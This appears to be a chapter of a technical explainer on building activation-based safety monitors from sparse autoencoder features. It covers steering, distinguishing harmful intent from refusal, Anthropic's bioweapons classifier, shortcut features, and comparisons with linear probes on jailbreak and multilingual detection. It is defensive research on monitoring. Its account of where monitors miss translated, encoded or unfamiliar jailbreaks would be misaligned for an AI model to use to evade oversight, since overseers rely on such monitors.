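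The test texts should also mix subjects. In experiments on artificial data, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that some features which fired for a concept on its own did not fire when a second concept was present, like the football feature in the earlier cookery example. The effect was mild in the wider SAEs. A real scam may mention a charity, a sick relative and a bank in one paragraph, so a test that uses only textbook scams could overestimate the feature's sensitivity.

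### Steering, ablation and the model's weights

Specificity and sensitivity describe when a feature fires. To find out whether it affects the model's output, researchers steer it by holding it at a chosen strength while the model runs. Setting the strength to zero is called ablation. Templeton and colleagues steered a feature for errors in code in both directions. When they held the feature at three times its usual maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet predicted an error message for correct code. When they held it at a large negative strength, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Templeton and colleagues had interpreted the feature only from texts on which it fired, so these results are independent evidence for the interpretation.

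The model wrote a scam email when researchers steered it with the scam feature at ten times its maximum, which shows that this feature also influences the output. It does not show that the feature fires whenever the model helps with fraud. The model might write a convincing fake invoice using other features, with this one at zero. Ten times the maximum is also far outside what the researchers saw in ordinary text.

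*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector r_i determines when the feature fires, and the decoder vector d_i is what the feature then adds to the residual stream. Steering and ablation test the effects of d_i. A monitor depends on r_i, so even a perfect steering result doesn't show whether the feature fires on the right inputs.

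Liu and Deng compare both vectors with the model's own weights, without using any example texts. Let v_t be the vector with which the model represents token t at its input, and u_t the vector with which it scores t as the next token. Then

input score of t = r_i · v_t

output score of t = N(d_i) · u_t

where N is the normalisation that the model applies before choosing a token. Tokens with high input scores tend to turn the feature on, and the feature makes tokens with high output scores more likely. One feature in Gemma-2-9B has "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice" among its ten highest output scores, so its label hardly needs further explanation.

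Under one definition, a feature is semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B passed, although this share depends on the chosen thresholds. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features that passed on the input side were mostly in early layers, and those that passed on the output side were mostly in later layers.

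Ablation confirmed that these scores predict effects on the model's output. Removing a semantic feature on prompts that strongly activated it changed the logit of its top token. The change was larger than for a comparable non-semantic feature in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

Other features mainly affect attention, which moves information between tokens in a transformer. Some influence which earlier tokens the model attends to, and others make their own token attract attention. Ablating one of these features changed the relevant attention far more than ablating a comparison feature did, with median ratios of at least 43 for the first kind and 9 for the second. Such a feature could be labeled "weapons" because it fires on texts about weapons, even though its role is to direct attention to some part of a sentence. It might still work in a monitor, but the engineer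 would have less reason to expect it to fire on differently structured texts about weapons. Failing the semantic test is weaker evidence against a feature, because an abstract subject such as fraud has no single family of similar words.

### Topic, intent, assistance and refusal

Even if a feature passes all of these tests, it is still unclear what an alarm means. For example, a man might make a harmless request by asking how his grandmother can recognise a fake bank email. Someone else might make a harmful one by asking for a fake email that will trick a bank's customers into revealing their passwords. The model might answer or refuse either request.

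| | Harmless request, answered | Harmless request, refused | Harmful request, refused | Harmful request, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation mentions fraud | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The user intends harm | no | no | yes | yes |
| The model gives real help with fraud | no | no | no | yes |
| The model refuses | no | yes | yes | no |

A feature for the topic fires in all four cases, so a monitor using it would flag the grandson along with the criminal. A feature for refusal would miss the criminal who gets his email and would flag the grandson when the model wrongly turns him away. Only a feature for assistance separates the last column from the others, and detecting it requires the model's answer as well as the user's prompt. Some answers don't fit neatly into any row, as when the model agrees to help but writes an email too unconvincing to fool anyone.

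Intent is harder, because the model has only the text. The harmful request could come from a company testing its own staff, and a criminal could ask the grandson's question to learn what people look out for. A detector can at most measure how harmful the request appears. Text classifiers have the same difficulty. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its classifier's genuine false alarms came mainly from trigger words in contexts without harmful intent.

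An engineer can test which of the four a feature tracks by recording its strength on many conversations from each column. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the same four groups in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using whole activations rather than SAE features. At the last token of the user's request, activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, after the markers that close the user's turn, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the first position therefore mostly reflected harmfulness, and those at the second mostly reflected the decision to refuse.

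They then estimated one direction for harmfulness and one for refusal, and tested them by steering. They added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered no. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while steering along the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. Max-pooling over a whole prompt, including the closing markers, could therefore mix two signals that are separate at individual tokens.

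A model's activations also distinguish between kinds of harm. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear readout for ten categories on the last token of the prompt, and the readout reached an average AUC of 0.937. The AUC was already 0.903 at the first layer, so much of the information may come from fairly simple properties of the wording. All the prompts were harmful, so the result does not show that the readout could distinguish the criminal's request from the grandson's.

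Other features, like the one in Claude 3 Sonnet, respond to harm in general. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes one such feature as a "Broad Spectrum Content Moderation Gate" and links it to prompts about drug purchases, cryptocurrency scams, hate speech and many other subjects. An alarm from such a feature might justify a closer look, but a reviewer would need another detector to tell whether the conversation was about fraud.

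Detecting assistance may require features that describe a whole answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports an experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in which researchers averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant incorrectly answered 95. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned arithmetic and digits, while the strongest turn-averaged feature responded to incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying one turn from a set of ten (74% correct, against 95% for ordinary features), because ordinary features often capture specific phrases. An incorrect answer to a puzzle is much easier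 to recognise than an email that would actually deceive a bank's customers.

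## Training a classifier on features: the bioweapons experiment

An engineer who doesn't trust any single feature can train a classifier on all of them. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tried this with prompts related to biological weapons in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024). They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The study is still a useful case because it covers the whole process, from training the SAE to finding out what the classifier had learned.

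### The task and the test sets

The classifier had to sort prompts into harmful and harmless. The harmless prompts included ordinary biology questions, such as one from a student about recovering from pneumonia, so a feature for biology in general would be of little use. Because the labels describe prompts, the classifier does not detect whether the model helps with a harmful request.

Bricken and colleagues present the classifier as one of several possible defences against harmful answers, along with fine-tuning and system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to the model). They hope it would fail on different prompts from the others, so that combining them would prevent more harmful answers.

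They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several sets:

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Synthetic 1 | prompts from the same distribution as the training data |
| Synthetic 2 | another set of synthetic prompts |
| Synthetic 3 | Synthetic 2 translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in formats such as base64 |
| Synthetic 4 and 5 | two further synthetic sets |
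| Human | prompts written by people |

Base64 is a standard way of rewriting data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A person can't read the result, but a capable language model often can.

The experiments used middle-layer activations from two models. One was an 18-layer research model that Anthropic had also used to study how models continue sequences such as the days of the week. The other was Claude 3 Sonnet, with a new SAE of 1 million features.

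### Two kinds of penalty

Both classifiers are logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum into a probability. Let y be +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. The classifier on features has the score s = v · f + c, and training minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−y s)) + α Σ |v_i|

where the first sum runs over the prompts and the second over the features. The classifier on raw activations has the score s = w · x + c and minimises

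Σ log(1 + exp(−y s)) + α Σ w_j²

The first term is small when the scores have the right sign and a large magnitude. The second term penalizes large weights, which might fit accidents of the training data, and α sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty is separate from the sparsity penalty used to train the SAE.

The penalty on absolute values is called L1, and the penalty on squares is called L2. Reducing a weight from 0.01 to 0 lowers the L1 penalty by 0.01α but the L2 penalty by only 0.0001α, where α is the penalty's strength. L1 therefore sets the weight of any feature that contributes little to exactly zero, leaving a list of features short enough for a person to read. In raw activations, the information about a subject is spread over many coordinates, so a short list of coordinates would be no more meaningful than the full list and might lose information.

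In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) later trained similar classifiers at OpenAI on a snapshot of ChatGPT-4o. The type of penalty made no difference to performance, so the main reason to use an L1 penalty on features is that it makes the classifier easier to inspect.

Bricken and colleagues chose the α that performed best on Synthetic 1, or on Synthetic 2 in the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment, so the results on the set used to choose it are slightly optimistic. They also therefore tuned both classifiers for synthetic prompts rather than human ones.

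### Conversation tags and extra biology text

Anthropic trained its chat models on conversations in which tags mark the turns of the human and the assistant. Bricken and colleagues found that, for a classifier on features, the training data for the language model, the SAE and the classifier must either all include these tags or all omit them. Adding the tags to the classifier's data improved the performance of classifiers trained on features, and consistent tags also mattered for those trained on raw activations.

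A likely reason is that a chat model processes text differently when nothing marks who is speaking. An SAE trained on one format then has to decompose activations that were rare in its training data. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet have this problem because their training text contained no conversations. Tillman and Mossing addressed it by training their SAE on ordinary text first and then on 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. They also converted plain passages into user messages before running the model on them.

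The SAE's training text also has to contain enough about the subject. In September 2024, Anthropic published a short note by four of the same researchers on searching for bioweapons features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the dictionary with 34 million features had few that were specific to bioweapons. At first, the most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things such as bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers then added synthetic texts about biological weapons to the SAE's training data, a step called oversampling. Afterwards, the most important feature for predicting harmful prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens.

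Oversampling a rare subject helps an SAE learn a feature for it because the SAE has a limited number of features and its training loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose a feature for the subject would reduce the error by 1 on each token where the subject appears, but this happens on only one token in a million. The feature would then reduce the average loss by 0.000001. A feature for some detail of punctuation might reduce the error by just 0.01, but on 1% of tokens, which would reduce the average loss by 0.0001, a hundred times as much. If oversampling raises the rare subject's share to 1% of tokens, its feature reduces the average loss by 0.01, and the SAE is likely to learn it.

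In the classifier study, oversampling improved the results on every set except the human one. The added texts were synthetic, like the classifier's training prompts, so some of the new features may fit the style of synthetic prompts better than that of real ones. Oversampling is also a limited remedy for missing features because the engineer must know in advance which subjects to add.

This step may be unnecessary for more common subjects. Tillman and Mossing added no task-specific text to their SAE's training data, but given enough labelled examples, their feature classifiers still detected harassment and violence better than ordinary probes did. Both subjects are far more common in ordinary text than biological weapons.

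### One token or the whole prompt

Bricken and colleagues compared max-pooling with using only the last token, where the model may have gathered information from the whole prompt. Max-pooling gave the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. They say features outperformed raw activations on every synthetic set because of max-pooling. On the human set, however, the last token worked better. They aren't sure why, but suggest that with so many active features, the classifier may have overfitted to the synthetic data by learning patterns that don't occur elsewhere.

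One can also max-pool raw activations, by keeping the highest value of each coordinate, but this tends to destroy information. In the earlier two-dimensional example, cookery has the direction (1, 0), football (−0.5, 0.87) and tax (−0.5, −0.87). At strength 2, a token about cookery has the activation (2, 0), and one about tax has approximately (−1, −1.73).

| Tokens in the prompt | Max-pooled activation | Max-pooled features (cookery, football, tax) |
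|---|---|---|
| cookery | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| cookery and tax | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |

Both coordinates of the tax token are negative, so taking the maximum discards them and leaves the two prompts with identical values. The features still distinguish the prompts because each subject has its own strength, which is never negative.

Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooling in ChatGPT-4o helped probes on features considerably but made probes on raw activations worse. This affects how much of the advantage over raw activations can be attributed to the features themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that max-pooled raw activations were too weak a baseline, and that results on a single classification task may not carry over to others.

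The best choice also depends on the task. When Tillman and Mossing classified film reviews as positive or negative with few labelled examples, the last token worked better than max-pooling. They think the model sums up a review's sentiment at its end, so earlier tokens mostly add noise. The case for max-pooling is stronger when a harmful request is in the middle of a long prompt.

### Where each classifier did better

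With max-pooling, the classifier on features did about as well as the one on raw activations on the synthetic sets, or perhaps slightly better, for both the 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. On the human-written set, the classifier on raw activations did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet. A deployed monitor would read prompts written by people, so this result is the more worrying one for features, though it comes from only one test set.

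Features had their clearest advantage over raw activations on Synthetic 3, which contains translated and encoded prompts. With a dictionary trained on 90% biology data, the feature classifier reached an ROC AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier trained on raw activations. This means the feature classifier scores a random harmless prompt as more harmful than a random harmful one 4% of the time, compared with 10% for the raw-activation classifier. The gap was smaller on Synthetic 2, which contains the same prompts in their original form.

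In another example from Bricken and colleagues, the raw classifier changed its label for the pneumonia question when the question was written in text-message shorthand, while the feature classifier labelled both versions harmless. They take these results as evidence that features may generalise better to new formats. One plausible explanation is that some features respond to a concept in any language, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does, while a probe may also pick up directions that depend on the wording.

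In other experiments, features did worse across languages. When Tillman and Mossing trained on English passages and tested on other languages, max-pooled features transferred worse than raw activations from the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations because it did not fire on the French phrase. Whether a classifier on features works across languages therefore depends on which features it uses, and oversampling a subject might help by producing better ones.

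Synthetic 3 is also a narrower test than it appears. Translating the prompts changes their wording but keeps their content, including any accidental differences between the harmful and harmless ones. The researchers found such a difference when they inspected the classifier's weights.

### A shortcut in the synthetic data

To find out what the classifier on features had learned, Bricken and colleagues read the prompts that activated the features with the largest weights. One feature had a large negative weight, meaning that it counted as evidence of harmlessness. It responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as text length or heading style, which have little to do with whether a request is dangerous.

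They then counted how often the feature fired in each test set. In Synthetic 1, 2 and 3, it fired on 10% to 15% of prompts, and a large majority of these were harmless. The training data came from the same distribution as Synthetic 1, so the classifier had learned a real pattern in its data. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation, or a shortcut, because it helps with this data but not with the underlying task.

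The study does not explain how the pattern arose. If a language model wrote the prompts, it may have associated harmless biology with students and researchers and added academic instructions to those prompts more often. A classifier could learn this pattern even if nobody intended it.

Suppose that half of 1,000 training prompts are harmful and that 120 ask for academic formatting, of which 100 are harmless and 20 harmful. (The counts are invented.) The odds of being harmless are 5 to 1 with such an instruction and 400 to 480, or 0.83 to 1, without one. A logistic regression that used only the presence of this feature, with no penalty, would give it the weight

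−(log 5 − log 0.83) ≈ −1.8

which is enough to turn a fairly confident verdict of "harmful" into an uncertain one.

An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. When the team set the feature's strength to zero and retrained the classifier, performance fell on Synthetic 1, 2 and 3. Synthetic 4 and 5 showed no such loss, and the effect on the human set was neutral. Synthetic 1, 2 and 3 contain the same shortcut as the training data, so a classifier scores higher on them by using it. One of these is the translated set, so part of the AUC of 0.96 may come from academic instructions that the SAE still detected after translation.

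The researchers also showed that this shortcut could make both kinds of classifier judge harmful prompts harmless. The raw classifier had evidently learned the shortcut too, but its weights apply to coordinates that mix many concepts, so nobody could have identified academic formatting as the cause by reading them. With features, the team could identify the problem, trace it to the data and, in principle, correct the data by making such formatting instructions equally common in harmful and harmless prompts.

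Deleting the feature is a weaker remedy, since other features may carry the same information. Fomin also used the tests that leave out one dataset at a time to look for shortcuts among the features of malicious-prompt classifiers. If w_j is a feature's weight with all the datasets and w_j^(−i) its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A feature whose weight goes from −1.8 to −0.2 when one dataset is missing has a retention of about 0.11, so its usefulness depends mostly on that dataset. Fomin counted features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. By this measure, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights in Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts, compared with 44% in Gemma-3-27B. Other reasonable thresholds gave between 14% and 56% for Llama. Removing the 14 shortcuts in Llama changed the overall AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because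 the remaining features compensated.

Fomin's results also show that a shortcut can be hard to recognise from its firing rates. Six of the 14 shortcuts fired much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, as a good feature would, and only leaving out a dataset showed that they were unreliable. The academic-formatting feature was easier to spot because its subject was obviously irrelevant.

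Bricken and colleagues think that features are particularly well suited to finding spurious correlations in labelled text. They consider individual neuron activations the next best option, though these are less interpretable and less specific. Word counts are easy to interpret but miss abstract patterns.

Other methods now work without an SAE. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model propose patterns in the training text and write each one as a small test that a computer can run. They keep the patterns that predict a label, then edit examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's prediction shifts, the classifier relies on that pattern. For two older text models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, the method confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns in one and six in the other, including well-known shortcuts based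 on negation and repeated words. A test for academic formatting would be easy to write this way, provided the language model proposed that pattern.

Ordinary probes can also reveal flaws in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a collection of texts by humans and ChatGPT in which a punctuation feature predicted the author surprisingly well. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. They also trained a linear probe on the same task and ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text. It responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have led them to the same flaw. A classifier on features still has the advantage of splitting its score into many separate contributions, whereas a probe has only one direction to inspect. If a probe combined a strong, legitimate signal with a weak shortcut, its strongest responses might show only the legitimate signal.

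### A decision tree that people can read

Even a short list of weighted features takes some work to interpret, because the classification depends on their sum. A decision tree instead applies a series of tests, each checking whether one feature's strength exceeds a threshold. Bricken and colleagues present a simplified tree of depth two, which applies two tests to each prompt. The first test is the same for every prompt, and the second depends on the first result, so the tree uses three features. One fires on mentions of dangerous pathogens, and the other two on more specific technical subjects related to their misuse. All the thresholds were close to zero, so in effect each test checks only whether a feature fired.

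A reviewer can follow every step of a decision tree's verdict, which is harder with a sum of dozens of terms. The tree can also respond to combinations of features, which makes it more flexible than a watch list. A pathogen feature alone might fire on a student's homework, but together with a second feature it could justify an alarm.

The decision trees were less accurate than logistic regression, even at depth five, the depth that did best on Synthetic 1. A tree of depth five can use up to 31 features, but it checks only five for each prompt. It may therefore miss many weak signals that together indicate a harmful request, whereas logistic regression can add them up.

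Decision trees trained on features did better than trees trained on raw activations, as the researchers expected if each feature represents a single concept. The comparison puts raw activations at a disadvantage, though, because each question in a tree can use only one coordinate, and a concept that lies along a diagonal direction would take many questions to detect. The researchers suggest using a tree when ease of understanding matters more than performance.

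### What was left in the SAE residual

Bricken and colleagues tested whether a classifier on features performs worse because it lacks the SAE residual. They trained a separate logistic regression on the residual, added its predicted probability to the list of feature strengths, and trained the usual L1 classifier on the combined list. This classifier matched the one trained on raw activations in the cases where features alone had done worse.

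The addition makes the classifier harder to interpret, since nobody can tell what the residual's probability is based on. But that probability is a single number with its own weight, so a reviewer can still see how much a classification depends on it.

More surprisingly, a classifier trained on the residual alone classified prompts about as well as one trained on the features or the raw activations. If the dictionary had captured everything relevant to the task, one might expect the residual to contain little of use. The authors did not investigate further, but suggest shrinkage as an explanation. The SAE's sparsity penalty makes feature strengths too low, so a small part of every active feature stays in the residual.

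In the earlier cookery example, shrinkage from 2 to 1.9 leaves a residual of (0.1, 0), compared with (0, 0) on a token without cookery. A classifier can give the residual 20 times as much weight, which makes it as useful as the full signal unless other errors are large enough to obscure it.

There is good evidence that shrinkage occurs. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that an SAE's encoder must both decide which features are active and estimate how strong they are. The L1 penalty is necessary for deciding which features are active, but it biases the estimates of their strength. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured this bias by keeping the features an SAE had selected and adjusting only their strengths to minimise the error. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, the strengths rose by nearly a quarter on average, and the adjustment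 closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. For a TopK SAE, which has no such penalty, the average strength did not change.

None of this shows that shrinkage explains the classification result, because the residual also contains concepts for which the dictionary has no feature, and some of them may help identify harmful prompts. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with SAEs trained on clinical text. The general-purpose SAEs left more structure in the residual that a linear function could predict, which suggests that they missed patterns they could have represented. Bricken and colleagues oversampled biology text, which should reduce this problem, but how much of it remained is unknown. Repeating their experiment with a TopK SAE would help separate the two explanations. If a classifier trained on its residual still worked well, shrinkage could not be the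 main reason.

### Checklist for repeating the experiment

- Collect harmless prompts on the same subject as the harmful ones, and match the two groups in length, tone, formatting and apparent author.
- Keep at least one set of human-written prompts out of all training and tuning. Bricken and colleagues chose their penalties on synthetic data and then got their least favourable comparison for features on the human set.
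- Use the same conversation tags in the SAE's training text and the classifier's prompts as in the language model's own training.
- If the subject is rare, add text about it to the SAE's training data, preferably from more than one source, and check which new features appear.
- Compare several layers. The bioweapons study used the middle one, but Tillman and Mossing got their best results about three-quarters of the way through ChatGPT-4o.
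- Try both the last token and max-pooling for features, and give the linear probe whichever way of combining tokens suits it best.
- Vary the number of features. Tillman and Mossing found that about 1,000 worked well, but with plenty of labelled data they could detect harassment competitively with only 10.
- Read the prompts behind the largest positive and negative weights, then retrain with each data source left out to find features that depend on one source.
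- Train a classifier on the SAE residual as well. When combining it with the features, use predictions for prompts that it was not trained on, since its predictions on its own training prompts will be overconfident.
- Report the detection rate at a low false-positive rate as well as the AUC, separately for each test set, so that good results on synthetic prompts cannot hide poor ones on human prompts.

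## Comparing features with simpler detectors

A linear probe needs only labelled examples and the activations that the model already computes. A dictionary is therefore worth adding only if it improves detection or makes the detector easier to understand. In the 2024 bioweapons experiment, features and raw activations performed about equally well. Raw activations performed better in most later comparisons, but features performed better in two. Differences in tasks and baselines explain at least part of the disagreement.

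### Unfamiliar jailbreaks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected features to have an advantage on data unlike the training data. They reasoned that a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features is less able to learn accidental patterns in its training set. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025) by detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

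They trained on 4,046 prompts, built from harmful requests in HarmBench and ordinary instructions in Alpaca, both public datasets. They put some of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks. They also wrote harmless prompts that look harmful, such as one asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts came from other datasets and included two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks that were absent from training. They labeled harmful requests as harmful even when a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing.

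A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and on held-out prompts of the same kind, and above 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. No single feature could fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 features fit the training prompts and did well on similar ones, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the out-of-distribution set, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

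The SAEs had been trained on text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's replies, so the team trained them further on real chat data. This closed only about half of the gap between them and the linear probe.

To avoid having to choose features, the researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. This probe can use every feature in the dictionary and lacks only the SAE residual. Compared with a probe on x, its AUC was 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, where it scored about 0.95. When the SAE was trained further on chat, the loss on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039. An engineer who tested only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the dictionary kept everything relevant.

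The team then gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They describe this result as disheartening, but not enough on its own to justify the decision. Other groups had also reported that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting deception, removing knowledge from models and steering them. The few successes seemed to involve narrow or contrived tasks. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour in models and flaws in datasets.

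The comparison was slightly unfair to features because the linear probe benefited from a data cleanup that the SAE had made possible. While inspecting the features that best separated the two datasets, the researchers noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so the researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison.

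*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) reports a much larger gap. The preprint introduces SAEGuardBench, a benchmark that compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models.

| Model | AUC, raw activations | AUC, SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

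According to Rahman, the gap persisted with other layers, wider SAEs and non-linear classifiers. The proposed cause is that SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, regardless of how useful a direction is for safety. Suppose one coordinate of an activation has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, and harmful and harmless prompts differ only in the second. An SAE could drop the second coordinate and still keep 99% of the variance, but a detector using its features could not tell the prompts apart.

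As evidence, Rahman found that one component of the directions related to safety accounts for 13% of the variance in the reconstructions but 58% in the SAE residuals. These are shares of different totals, so they don't show how much of the signal the SAE lost. Lost information would push the AUC for Llama-3.1-8B down towards 0.5, but 0.477 is slightly worse than guessing, so this classifier may have learned a pattern that reversed on the test data. The size of the gap on that model is therefore weak evidence about dictionaries in general. The smaller gap on the 70B model is closer to what the DeepMind team found.

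### Scarce data and wrong labels

Both studies gave the probe plenty of correctly labelled examples. An engineer looking for a rare kind of misuse may have only a few, some of them mislabelled. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether features help in such conditions on 113 two-way classification tasks, ranging from detecting grammatical errors to predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page.

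The researchers modeled the comparison on how an engineer would choose a classifier in practice, by trying several and using the one that scores best on validation data. They followed this procedure twice for each task, first with five kinds of classifier on raw activations and then with classifiers on 16 or 128 features added to the candidates. If the features are useful, the second run should end with a higher test score. This design avoids the common mistake of training classifiers on many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test set.

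With ample, balanced data from Gemma-2-9B, the procedure chose a feature classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding features did not meaningfully raise the average AUC at any setting. Features also did not help on average when the researchers randomly flipped up to half of the training labels. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as translated prompts, logistic regression on raw activations generally did better than the feature classifiers.

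A feature can still be useful when labels are wrong. In one of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fires on ungrammatical sentences, and many of its apparent mistakes on a well-known grammar dataset turned out to be errors in the labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of 1,000 labels. On the mislabelled sentences, this feature was more accurate than a classifier on 128 features, which was considerably more accurate than the linear probe. The SAE had learned the feature without labels, so label errors could not distort it. Over all the sentences, however, all three methods were about equally accurate.

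An engineer could use such a feature to find examples worth relabelling and then train a probe on the corrected data. The researchers also found many of the same errors by checking the sentences where the linear probe disagreed with the labels.

### Combining the tokens

These tests on the 113 tasks all used only a prompt's last token. Bricken and colleagues had attributed the success of features on their synthetic prompts to max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest activation across the prompt, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried it on 60 of the tasks. Features beat the raw-activation baseline on 2.2% of tasks when both used the last token, and on 19.6% when the features were max-pooled over the whole prompt.

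The second comparison gives the features more text to work with. To give raw activations the same opportunity, the researchers trained an attention probe, which learns which tokens to consult as well as what to look for in them. For tokens with activations x_t, its score is

score = Σ_t a_t (v · x_t), with a_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ_s exp(q · x_s)

The vector q determines how much weight each token receives, and v determines what the token contributes. Suppose a prompt has three tokens for which q · x_t is 0, 0 and 3, and v · x_t is −1, −1 and 2. The weights are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, and the score is 1.73. A plain average of the contributions would be 0, because the two irrelevant tokens would cancel out the relevant one.

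When the researchers let both the features and the baseline use either the last token or the whole prompt, the features' share of wins fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent gain from max-pooling had come from a weak baseline.

The same issue affects the most favourable study of safety-related classification. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested features from three Gemma 2 models on tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and detecting toxicity in five languages. They summed each feature's strength over all the tokens, then recorded 1 if the total exceeded 1 and 0 otherwise. A feature with strength 0.3 on each of five tokens therefore gets a 1, the same as a feature with strength 20 on a single token.

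Their score was macro-F1. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of correct alarms and R the detection rate. The detector in the earlier example of 10,000 conversations has P = 90/189 and R = 0.9, so its F1 is 0.62. Macro-F1 averages this number over the classes, so a common class counts no more than a rare one.

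On multilingual toxicity, features reached a macro-F1 of 0.85 to 0.90 across different amounts of training data, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations. But the features came from every token, while the raw-activation baseline used only the last one, so the difference could come from the features, the additional tokens or both. Kantamneni and colleagues make the same criticism of this study. An attention probe on raw activations from every token of the same texts would separate the two effects.

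The results across languages are also mixed. Classifiers trained on English toxicity still worked on Spanish, Russian and German, but scored 15% to 20% lower than classifiers trained on the target language. They did better on the original texts than on English translations, which suggests that some features respond to toxicity in several languages. Using all the features gave the highest individual scores in transfer, but a small set of features with the largest average difference between toxic and harmless texts scored higher on average and varied less. An engineer who cannot test every language in advance might prefer the smaller set.

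### From synthetic examples to real messages

The best evidence for features comes from a commercial detector of personal data. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built it with Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents (Goodfire, *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, 2025). For privacy reasons, they could train it only on synthetic messages. Builders of a bioweapons monitor face the same problem because real examples are rare and sensitive.

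The detector classifies each token using activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model. The researchers trained an SAE with 32,768 features on English and Japanese text. They compared classifiers that used SAE features with several that used raw activations, including attention probes, and with DeBERTa, a small language model they fine-tuned for the task.

All the detectors were then tested on finding personal data in real messages, which varied more in length and format than the synthetic ones. Classifiers on features had higher recall than any classifier on raw activations, and their performance dropped considerably less between synthetic and real data. Attention probes came closer to the feature classifiers than simpler probes did. This test is more demanding than Gallifant and colleagues' because the baselines had access to more than one token.

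The fine-tuned DeBERTa model matched the features when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat them when covering half of an item was enough. Goodfire argues that its method is more adaptable because an operator can add a new probe without retraining the existing ones. The same is true of probes on raw activations.

The report also gives an F1 score of 96% for the feature classifier and 51% for the same Llama model when prompted to find personal data itself. That comparison shows how much a trained classifier can extract from activations, but not whether a dictionary is necessary.

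Goodfire was surprised that features did better and offers several possible explanations. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than in earlier studies. The dictionary was smaller relative to the model, so it may have split concepts into fewer narrow features. The task required a label for each token, whereas most earlier tasks required one label for a whole prompt. Many messages were also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. On English data alone, without the shift to real messages, raw activations did better than features.

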